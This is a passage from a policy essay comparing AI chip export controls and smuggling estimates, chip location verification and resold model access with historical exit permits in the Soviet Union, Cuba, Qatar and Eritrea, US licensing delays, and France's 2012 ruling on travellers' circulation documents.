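A simplified version of the calculation assumes that three quarters of the Supermicro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all of the rest reached China. That is about 191,000 H100-equivalents, which falls to 153,000 when only 80 percent are counted. If these are a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's median for this method, from thousands of simulated combinations, is 530,000.

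Changing only the detection rate gives very different results:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's range for the diversion method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the range comes from uncertainty about detection. The main text gives plausible detection rates of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent.

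Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its median partly on its estimates that 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud are detected. It argues that investigators detect more chip smuggling than drug smuggling because a smuggler's business records reveal earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but a single rate may not suit both large and small cases. Of the cases in the table, a $2.5 billion scheme is presumably much easier to notice than a student carrying six chips. If a few very large schemes move most of the chips, investigators may already have found more than a quarter of the total.

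The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops the next month. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass these sellers, which raises the total to about 144,000.

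The method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its weak point is sales per seller, for which the high estimate is 59 times the low one.

Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the diversion method, and gets a narrower range than either method produces alone. The extra precision is justified only if the methods make independent errors, but they share some evidence. Epoch AI says that some of the chips in a *Financial Times* investigation of the Chinese market may also appear in the Supermicro indictment.

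Other estimates are close to this one, but they aren't independent checks either. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter *ChinaTalk* built on that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI modelled its resale method on the think tank's work.

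There is much less evidence from buyers. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the research organisation C4ADS, examines Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It finds that universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million. Many were part of large orders for mixed equipment, and the sellers were often regional firms with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

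The 56 chips in published contracts neither support nor undermine an estimate of 660,000, because most buyers are companies that do not publish their contracts. The contracts also do not show when a chip entered China. One state institute bought four A100s, which have needed an export licence since October 2022, but a dealer could have imported them lawfully before then. The contracts do show that public institutions were willing to list restricted chips in official paperwork, which suggests that buyers inside China had little fear of punishment.

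### Why smuggling pays

Smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. One broker in its table received $103 million for chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price. Another received $230 million for chips worth $180 million, a markup of only 28 percent.

The rule for evasion from the pass laws, G > pL + c, applies here with different terms. Suppose a smuggler buys a chip for 1 and sells it for m, but loses it entirely if officials seize it on the way. If p is the chance of seizure, the trade makes money on average when

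(1 − p) × m > 1, or p < 1 − 1/m

To make the trade unprofitable, the authorities would have to seize more than 22 percent of chips at a markup of 28 percent, and more than half if the chips resell at double the price. The formula ignores shipping, middlemen and the risk of prison, all of which lower these thresholds. It still shows why Epoch AI's 25 percent detection rate is a poor measure of deterrence. A case counts as detected even if investigators discover it a year after the chips arrive, when the smuggler has already been paid. In such cases, most of the deterrence has to come from the risk of prison.

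Buyers paid the markup because the lawful alternative was expensive for its computing power. That alternative was the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier controls. Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence for them. Epoch AI puts their combined computing power at about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. H100s cost about $25,000 each in two of the diversion cases, so even at double that price, a smuggled H100 would have been much cheaper for the same raw computing power. This comparison somewhat undervalues the H20, since its fast memory makes it good at running finished models.

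The April 2025 licence requirement blocked legal sales of even the H20 to China. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally over the next three months or so. Demand on the grey market appeared to ease after Washington lifted the restriction in July. Arrests fell similarly when Pretoria suspended its 72-hour limit, and the two cases have similar problems as evidence. China soon restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether smuggling picked up again.

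### How much compute the controls still deny

The $18 billion that Chinese companies spent on H20s would have bought about 720,000 H100s at $25,000 each. They received the raw computing power of 220,000, so the controls deprived them of about 500,000 H100-equivalents on these purchases alone. This is three quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips. The figure is rough because Nvidia might not have had that many H100s to sell, but it also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies would have bought with money they never spent.

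If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, as Epoch AI estimates, the world has about 22 million and China about 2 million, or 9 percent of the total. Without controls, an economy of China's size would probably have a considerably larger share.

Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's compute at Epoch AI's lower estimate of 290,000 chips, and more than half at its upper estimate of 1.6 million. At the upper estimate, the controls would have failed to keep most of the hardware out. Chinese buyers would still have paid more for it and gone without technical help, because Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

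The controls probably still deny China a large amount of compute and make much of the rest more expensive, even though they are widely evaded. As with Simkins's estimate for the pass laws, evasion is easier to see than what the rules kept out, so reports of smuggling alone will make a control look weaker than it is.

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting them was generally lawful until the November 2026 rule, and tighter policing of smuggling alone would have given those companies more reason to do it.

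Policing the trade also costs little compared with its value. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Gerut says would double the workforce devoted to export controls. That whole budget, which would also cover many goods besides AI chips, is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Because a few schemes account for so much of the documented total, a modest number of investigators could in principle make a large difference, whereas South Africa's police had to find millions of people one at a time.

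### Checking where a chip is

An export licence is like a passbook without a photograph because it records who should have the chip but cannot confirm where the chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would try to tie the permission to the device. It would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking of exported AI chips or monitoring of stocks of them.

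The bill was close to passing at the start of December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The draft would allow facility inspections, declarations by companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Declarations are likely to be the cheapest option but also the weakest, because a company that lies about its end user will presumably also lie about where it keeps its chips.

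An inspection can confirm only that chips are in place on the day of the visit. One broker in Epoch AI's table arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

Location checks that time a signal are harder to fake because signals can travel only so fast. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the message has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer, provided that the reply comes from that chip.

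Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is more than enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait, or an approved data centre from a warehouse down the road.

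The industry has mainly objected that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, so the claim depends on Foster's memory, and he wants the bill to pass.

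Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they operate outside the United States. Dylan Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free. Requiring customers to use an anti-smuggling tool suggests that Nvidia thinks location checks have at least some use, although it gave no start date and announced the requirement three days before its chief executive faced the Senate.

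Even with free software, the checks cost money because someone has to investigate every chip that stops reporting. Most will have stopped for innocent reasons, such as a repair or a network fault. If the rule covered a million chips and one in a thousand stopped reporting each month, there would be 1,000 alarms a month, or perhaps 125 if the chips failed together in servers of eight. A few dozen people could probably handle this. The cost would rise quickly if the rule disabled chips automatically after a missed report, because a fault at an entitled user's data centre could then halt its work. Foreign customers may also dislike owning hardware that reports to an American company.

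Requiring location checks on future shipments would not affect the chips already in China. It also would not show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents compute in Malaysia through a front company, the chips are where they should be and would pass the check. Only a check on the customer could find that kind of evasion.

### Resold access to AI models

Access to a finished model is easier to pass on than a chip, because the user needs only an account, which can belong to someone else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection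 through which a customer's software sends requests to a model, and a reseller charges other people to send requests through its account.

The NCSC groups resellers with open models, which people can download and run without an account, so its statement doesn't show how much of the rise depends on resold access. The NCSC also says that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability. Shutting down the resellers might therefore make attacks slower and more expensive without preventing them.

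The AI companies evidently expect accounts to be resold, and OpenAI's 90-day rule on reusing identity documents is one defence. The rule limits how many accounts a person can verify, but does little to limit how many strangers then use each one. As with Moscow's "rubber flats", detecting the trade would require counting the people behind each registration.

An AI company can make that count much more easily than the Moscow police could, because every request passes through its own computers. But a successful lawful customer may also have heavy use by many people. A homework app may send questions from 50,000 pupils through one account, and from the volume alone it would resemble a reseller with 50,000 customers. A company that bans accounts for heavy use will ban some customers who are entitled to access.

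An attacker who buys resold access gets the main benefit of a borrowed passbook, since the company's records show the account holder's name instead of the attacker's. If the company closes the account, the buyer loses only what they prepaid and can look for another seller. L in the earlier formula is therefore close to zero for the buyer, and raising the chance of detection will mostly raise the price. Penalties would have to fall on the resellers, who have more accounts and more money at risk.

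Mistaken bans may also create customers for resellers. If Anthropic was wrong to ban the Russian user in New Zealand, and his appeal fails, buying from a reseller may be his easiest way to regain access. He would then be breaking the rules for the first time, and his requests would be mixed with those of people the company has good reason to exclude.

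## Permission to leave: exit visas and export licences

Exit permits let a state or employer stop people from leaving a country even if they have committed no offence. The state held this power in the Soviet Union and Cuba, and employers usually held it in Qatar. Eritrea grants permission so rarely that many people leave without asking. Companies seeking US licences to export AI chips go through similar steps, from application and review to conditions and appeal, and officials have a similar power to delay them.

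### The Soviet exit visa

Soviet citizens who wanted to emigrate applied to OVIR, the Interior Ministry's visa office. In the 1970s, an applicant for Israel generally needed an invitation from a relative there, a reference from work and, at any age, a statement from their parents about any money the applicant owed them. Asking for the reference revealed the plan to the employer, and many people lost their jobs as a result before OVIR had decided.

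OVIR usually announced refusals orally. Officials often refused applicants on the ground that they knew state secrets, even if they had left sensitive work many years earlier. Those refused became known as refuseniks. They could reapply after some months, and a few kept reapplying for well over a decade. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer in Moscow, first applied in 1970 and emigrated in 1987.

Soviet officials could change the number of departures without changing the rules. Jewish emigration, which made up most departures in the 1970s, fell from about 51,000 in 1979 to under 1,000 in 1986. The main reason was probably that relations with the United States had become much worse. A change in the security risk posed by applicants is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

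Soviet emigrants to Israel paid about 900 roubles, roughly seven months' average pay, for the visa and the compulsory loss of their citizenship. On 3 August 1972 a decree added a charge for any higher education they had received, ranging from about 4,500 roubles to more than 12,000 for a degree from Moscow State University. Officials argued that emigrants should repay what the state had spent on them, and a country does lose something when a doctor it trained moves away. But graduates who stayed never had to repay anything, and few who wanted to leave could have saved several years' wages.

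The charge on emigrating graduates raised little money and caused trouble with the US Congress. At a Politburo meeting on 20 March 1973, Leonid Brezhnev read out figures showing that about 900 graduates had paid some 4.4 million roubles in 1972. That is nearly 5,000 roubles each, or about three years' average pay. Brezhnev wanted the collection to stop because Congress was preparing to make trade concessions depend on free emigration. Officials stopped collecting the charge that spring, but Congress passed the measure anyway, as the Jackson–Vanik amendment.

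About 71,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev's government relaxed the controls. A law passed in May 1991 ended the general exit visa from January 1993. Russia kept a narrower restriction on people who had worked with state secrets. It can last five years, or ten with an extension.

### Paying to leave Cuba

Cuba's exit permit, the *tarjeta blanca* (white card), cost about $150. Travellers usually also needed a letter of invitation from someone abroad, which cost about $200. State salaries averaged around $20 a month, so the two documents cost about 17 months' salary, which a relative overseas often had to pay. People who stayed abroad for more than 11 months could lose their right to live in Cuba.

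Paying did not guarantee a permit. The government refused the blogger Yoani Sánchez about twenty times in five years, and doctors needed a release from the health ministry, which could take years.

Cuba abolished both the permit and the invitation letter on 14 January 2013. It kept some of the revenue from them by roughly doubling the price of a passport, to about $100. Sánchez flew to Brazil that February, and the government said about 185,000 Cubans travelled abroad that year. But officials could still refuse a passport in the public interest, and in December 2015 they again required specialist doctors to get permission to travel. Activists still found out at the airport that they could not leave.

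For most other Cubans, the main obstacle became getting a visa for another country. Nicaragua stopped requiring visas from Cubans in November 2021. Over the following fiscal year, US border officials recorded more than 220,000 encounters with Cubans, many of whom had flown to Nicaragua and travelled north.

### An employer's veto in Qatar

In Qatar, where migrants make up more than nine-tenths of the workforce, a foreign worker needed the employer's consent to leave the country. The official purpose was to stop workers from fleeing debts and unfinished contracts. In practice, an employer who owed wages could keep the worker in Qatar until he dropped his claim. Zahir Belounis, a French-Algerian footballer in a pay dispute with his club, could not leave for more than a year, until November 2013.

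A worker whose employer refused him permission to leave had some remedies. Under a 2009 law he could find a Qatari guarantor, or announce his departure in two newspapers, wait 15 days and obtain a certificate that he faced no claims. A law in force from December 2016 added a grievance committee, which had three working days to decide. These remedies did little for a labourer who had never heard of them or who needed to reach a dying parent that week. A court order barring a particular debtor from leaving would have served the official purpose without giving every employer a veto.

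Qatar removed the exit permit requirement for most private-sector workers in 2018 and extended the change to domestic workers and most other excluded groups in January 2020. Employers could still nominate up to 5 percent of their staff who would need permission to leave, and domestic workers had to give 72 hours' notice. Employers also kept some of their old power because they could still report a worker as having absconded, which could lead to arrest and deportation.

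### Eritrea, where permission is rare

Eritreans need an exit visa to leave the country, and the government seldom gives one to anyone of national service age. National service officially lasts 18 months, but many people have served for years with no fixed end. Border guards have had orders to shoot people who cross without permission.

In 2015 a United Nations commission of inquiry estimated that about 5,000 people were leaving Eritrea each month. UN sanctions investigators had reported in 2011 that military officers ran much of the smuggling and charged about $3,000 a person. If a third of the 60,000 people leaving each year paid that price, the trade was worth about $60 million a year. The one-third share is a guess. The evidence is also weaker than for Cuba's published fees, because the commission could not enter Eritrea and relied largely on people who had left. But the strict exit rule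 gave the officers who guarded the border something to sell, much as Moscow's residence rules did for the police.

The Eritrean government also offers a kind of permission after the fact. Eritreans who left illegally can regain access to consular services by signing a form expressing regret for the offence and paying a 2 percent tax on their income.

Eritrea and Ethiopia opened their border in September 2018, and for a few months people could cross without the usual permit. Refugee arrivals in Ethiopia rose from about 50 a day to nearly 400. That rate might not have lasted, since some of these people had presumably been waiting for years, but it suggests that the controls had been stopping many more people than smugglers were getting across. Eritrea began closing the crossings again that December.

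### How a chip gets an export licence

The exporter, not the foreign buyer, normally applies to BIS for a licence. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, sets out the timetable. BIS has nine days for an initial review. It may then consult other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to an Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a higher committee. BIS must settle the case or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time the applicant spends answering questions.

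The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approving an export licence application, denying it or returning it without action. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study by Congress's auditors, found that information on foreign buyers was spread across several systems, some of which reviewers could not easily access. Officials at these departments said they had at times recommended denial just to trigger the dispute process, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then had to share what it knew. This could delay an exporter's application by several weeks.

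Outright refusals are rare. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* gives these results for all licensed goods:

| Result | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 32,365 | 85% |
| Returned without action | 4,998 | 13% |
| Denied | 580 | 2% |

The Operating Committee heard 614 of the cases, and 45 went on to the higher committee.

The 2 percent refusal rate is a poor guide to how often officials refuse licences for AI chips to China, because these applications also cover firearms, aircraft parts and much else. Officials approved 69.9 percent of all applications for China in fiscal 2022 and denied or returned the rest, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Those applications took about 77 days on average, compared with about 40 for all countries.

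Refusal rates also omit the companies that never apply. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default, so an exporter has little reason to spend money on an application. BIS therefore expected 100 more applications a year when it replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for some AI chips in January 2026. Eritrea's refusal rate would be misleading in the same way, since few people of service age would bother to apply.

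An approved licence may carry conditions, for example on who can use the equipment. GAO reports that Defense Department officials identified seven licences from which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had removed conditions after the Operating Committee agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply. BIS does most of its checks on foreign users after the goods have shipped. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* records 1,840 such checks in that year, only 54 of them before shipment.

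A company refused a licence can appeal to the under secretary of commerce, who runs BIS. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a republished Bloomberg report from spring 2026, cites several unnamed people who said that the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence beforehand. If that is right, the company would be appealing to the person who had blocked its licence or allowed the refusal, whereas Qatar's grievance committee was at least separate from the employer.

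### From country tiers to the H200 rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers. Companies in 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits. Most other countries each faced a cap equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, though trusted companies could qualify for more and small orders were exempt. China and other countries under US arms embargoes still faced a presumption of denial.

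The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS called the rule "a sprawling, Biden-era regulatory disaster" in its 2025 report. But the announcement did not repeal it, and Morrison Foerster describe a long period in which companies could not be sure whether the parts restating earlier guidance still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, when it issued a new one. The new rule kept the worldwide reach of US controls over certain foreign-made chips and exempted qualifying American-owned buyers from the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

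Meanwhile, the US had loosened its controls on chip exports to China. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia and AMD could sell their H200 and MI325X chips to China for a 25 percent fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the licensing part into effect on 15 January.

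An exporter who wants case-by-case review has to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or reduce the factory capacity available to American customers. Its total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer must have procedures to keep forbidden users from reaching the chips over the internet. The exporter also has to list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

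BIS estimates that the 100 extra applications will take 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes each. The same document gives 29.7 minutes for the standard form. Neither figure can plausibly include the time needed to gather the evidence for these certificates.

The rule treats some Chinese companies better at home than abroad. Alibaba could have an H200 order for Beijing reviewed on its merits, but an order for its own data centre in Singapore would face a presumption of denial.

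The 25 percent charge seems to work as an import tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds went up alongside the new policy. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so the testing requirement brings them into the United States, where customs can tax them before they leave for China. They are probably routed this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

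Like the Cuban fee, the charge gives the government a financial reason to approve exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the normally confidential licensing records in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, a 25 percent charge on the approved chips would come to about $5.5 billion, or 12 times the budget the administration has requested for BIS.

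That money has probably not arrived. The records list the sales as "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia said it had stopped sending H200s to China despite holding some licences. If all the approved chips had shipped, they would have supplied more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, since an H200 has about the same raw power as an H100 and an MI325X has more. A US licence, like a white card, gives permission to leave, but the sale also depends on the Chinese government and on the buyer still wanting the chip.

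CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approved buyers include companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms. Alibaba and Tencent are both on the list, and BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for each.

### Official waiting times and the waits companies report

BIS reports that it processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, within the 90-day limit. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 in fiscal 2023. The 43-day government shutdown late in 2025 accounts for some of that year's average.

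Exporters describe much longer waits. In the CSIS survey, conducted from January to March 2026, 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22 percent reported averages within the legal limit. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026) reports a US-China Business Council survey in which 66 percent had licences pending for at least three months and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years.

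Both surveys have only 31 respondents, and CSIS recruited its respondents through industry associations that want faster licensing. Most were large semiconductor companies. A firm whose licence has been stuck for a year is also more likely to fill in a questionnaire about delays.

The official average and the companies' complaints could both be accurate, because an average for processed applications leaves out those still waiting. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, decides 90 in 30 days each and holds the other ten. It can report an average of 30 days for as long as it holds them. If it finally decides the ten after 400 days, the average for the whole group rises to 67 days, but most of that increase appears in a later year's report.

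Several CSIS respondents said that BIS was holding China licences at the final stage until its leaders settled on a policy. The median wait was 210 days for the 20 companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for the seven that did not. Both groups are small, and China cases may warrant longer review. A better official measure would be the age of every application still pending on a given date, broken down by destination.

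Delays also affect exports to allies. The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that licences to export chips to countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025. A person familiar with BIS's work told Bloomberg that such exports need a licence only if the chips could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist, so the average may reflect unusually difficult cases.

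### Staffing and discretion

The obvious explanation for the delays is a shortage of staff. GAO found that the part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, from about 114 per position to 174. BIS had no long-term staffing plan and had last tried to write one in 2016. Bloomberg later found that nearly a fifth of the licensing side's staff had left, including at least 15 licensing officers.

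But the loss of staff does not fully explain why reviews became much slower after 2023. If a fifth of 218 people left and nobody replaced them, about 174 remained, and 30,500 applications would be about 175 per person. That is almost the same load as in 2023, when the average review took 38 days. The comparison is crude, because some of those people write rules instead of reviewing applications, and a newcomer cannot replace an engineer with 20 years' experience. Still, it suggests that decisions at the top account for part of the delay.

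Bloomberg's sources say officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing soon after the administration took office, and that the pause lasted for months. When companies complained, Kessler reportedly told them to call him to get a licence approved. A person familiar with BIS's operations said tighter control had not caused a backlog, and a White House spokesman said the days of "rubberstamping" were over. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials also allege "micromanaging" under Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

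Officials can use the same discretion to speed a licence up. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. By BIS's figures, the Biden administration granted companies on the Entity List more than 2,100 licences, about 44 a month over four years. In the last nine months of 2025, BIS granted them 16, fewer than two a month. As with Soviet emigration, the change seems to have come mostly from official policy rather than from the applicants.

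This kind of discretion makes personal access to officials valuable. Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood. This is legal, and nothing in the survey suggests bribery. But a small exporter may not be able to afford such a firm, and could lose a sale to a larger competitor whose lawyers have those contacts.

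### What delay costs exporters and buyers

Of the companies that gave CSIS a figure, 76 percent had more than $10 million of exports held up. One reported $6.5 billion, which CSIS treats as an outlier that may reflect a whole product line. Companies may still make the delayed sales, but 54 percent said they had lost business or contracts because of delays, and 42 percent had paid to store goods while they waited.

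In Zheng's survey, 36 percent of companies reported losses of at least tens of millions of dollars, and 73 percent said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors. For 82 percent, a foreign supplier offered goods comparable to those awaiting a licence. When buyers have such an alternative, the delay costs the American seller money and denies the buyer very little. Nvidia's best chips probably have fewer close substitutes than the industrial and medical goods that some of these companies sell, so the survey is weak evidence against chip controls.

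Neither survey covered what foreign buyers lost by waiting. A buyer of ordinary machinery can turn to a German or Japanese supplier, but someone who has built a data centre around Nvidia's chips may have to leave it partly empty. Chips also lose value faster than most goods because better models appear so quickly, so after a two-year wait for a licence, nobody may want them at the original price.

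### The right to leave a country

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises everyone's right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this right binding on the states that join it. They may restrict departure by law where necessary for reasons such as national security or public order, so they must justify a refusal. The Soviet Union ratified the covenant in 1973 but did not let Slepak leave until 1987.

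Companies have no right to export chips comparable to the human right to leave a country. A government may refuse export licences by default and require an applicant to justify an exception. The applicant can still claim fair treatment and a prompt answer, but a delay costs it money and does not keep anyone from their family.

Licensing in advance is also easier to defend for chips than for people. After Qatar dropped its exit permits, its courts could still stop an individual debtor from leaving, and creditors could pursue some of those who had left. The United States has no reliable way to recover a chip from Shenzhen, so a check before export may be the only one that works.

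The two systems are more alike in how they encourage evasion. Eritrea's refusals of exit visas created customers for smugglers, as did the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Lawful sales of H200 chips might have shown whether a legal route takes business away from smugglers, but the chips have not shipped.

Export licensing sometimes applies to people. An American company needs a "deemed export" licence before it can share controlled technology or source code with certain foreign employees, even inside the United States. In Zheng's survey, 35 percent of companies complained of delays to these licences, and some described trouble recruiting foreign staff and rejections they considered unjustified. An engineer whose employer waits a year for a licence may be unable to do the job she was hired for, but she is still free to resign or leave the country.

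## What courts allowed: the French circulation booklet

In 1983 South Africa's Parliament took three months to weaken the Supreme Court ruling that had favoured contract workers. France's Constitutional Council has more power over parliament because it can strike down acts. In October 2012 it reviewed a law of 3 January 1969 that required people with no fixed home to carry a circulation document.

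The Council held that the state could register travellers by requiring the document and attaching each holder to a municipality. It objected to stricter rules for travellers without a regular income, to frequent reporting enforced by the threat of prison, and to a three-year wait before travellers could vote.

### Livret and carnet

The 1969 law replaced a 1912 law that required travellers to carry an "anthropometric" booklet recording their body measurements. The new law applied to people over 16 who had been without a fixed home for more than six months, and it created three documents. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2012-279 QPC du 5 octobre 2012* (2012), the Council's explanation of its ruling, describes how these documents worked by then.

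| Document | Who needed it | Official stamp | Maximum penalty for travelling without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special *livret* | People who did not live permanently in a vehicle, mostly fairground traders, and their staff | None | €1,500 fine |
| *Livret* | People who lived permanently in a vehicle or caravan and could prove a regular income | Once a year | €1,500 fine |
| *Carnet* | People who lived the same way but could not prove a regular income | Every three months | One year in prison |

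Each document was valid for five years, during which a carnet holder needed about 20 stamps and a livret holder about five. Holders could be fined up to €1,500 for missing a stamp and up to €750 for failing to show a livret to the police.

Applicants also had to choose a municipality to which the prefect, the state's local representative, would attach them. They did not have to live there, but it served as their address for marriage, tax, social security and voting. They generally had to keep the same municipality for at least two years. Attached travellers could not exceed 3 percent of a municipality's population, so a village of 500 could take 15. The prefect could make exceptions, for example to keep a family together.

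### The ruling of 2012

A fairground trader, named in the ruling as Jean-Claude P., challenged the law. The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2012-279 QPC of 5 October 2012* applied two tests. The equality test allows a law to treat people differently only if the difference relates directly to the law's purpose. The proportionality test requires a restriction on freedom of movement to serve public order and go no further than that purpose justifies.

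The Council accepted that Parliament wanted officials to be able to identify, find and contact people who had no fixed address. Such people are harder to find whatever their nationality or origin, so the Council saw no ethnic discrimination in requiring a document from them. It also considered the burden on their movement proportionate. For similar reasons, it allowed stricter rules for people who lived permanently in vehicles than for fairground traders who did not.

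It then struck down the carnet for two reasons. The first was that the law breached equality by using income to decide who needed which document, since having a regular income had no direct connection with identifying or contacting a traveller. This reasoning seems sound. Officials could ask a wage earner's employer where he was, but a traveller could also qualify for the livret with other regular income, which would not help them find him.

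The Council's other reason was that requiring a stamp every three months, together with a prison sentence for travelling without the carnet, restricted movement disproportionately. It did not say whether the stamp requirement alone would have been disproportionate. The surviving part of the law let the government set any interval of three months or more for livret holders, so the ruling probably depended on the combination of the stamp and the prison sentence.

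The Council upheld attachment to a municipality because travellers could still travel and settle where they chose. It left the 3 percent cap in place without discussing it separately. But it struck down the rule that travellers could join the electoral register only after three unbroken years of attachment to the same municipality, because the constitution does not allow the state to divide voters into categories. Pierre Hérisson, a senator who had reported to the prime minister on the law in 2011, had recommended the ordinary six-month wait.

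The ruling is weakest on the duty to carry a document. The Council did not ask whether attaching travellers to a municipality would have been enough to keep them in contact with the state. Hérisson, a moderate critic who wanted to keep the 3 percent cap, had already called the circulation documents obsolete and recommended abolishing them. A rule can therefore be constitutional even when the state has little practical need for it.

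An older decision, from 1993 and summarised in the commentary, suggests that the Council would have been stricter about a document that officials could refuse. The Council upheld a law that let officials require certain foreigners to declare their departure and obtain an exit visa. It did so because it understood that officials had to issue the visa to anyone who made the declaration, without judging whether the journey was a good idea, so the visa was in effect a form of registration rather than a licence.

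### From Ory's fine to repeal

Claude Ory lived in a caravan in Le Mans and had a carnet last stamped on 27 August 2003. Gendarmes stopped him on 29 February 2004 as he drove his truck to work. His next stamp was by then about three months overdue. He also had no vehicle insurance, which he never disputed. Two years later gendarmes stopped him again, took him to the station and questioned him for four hours. He learned there that a court had fined him €150 in his absence for the missing stamp.

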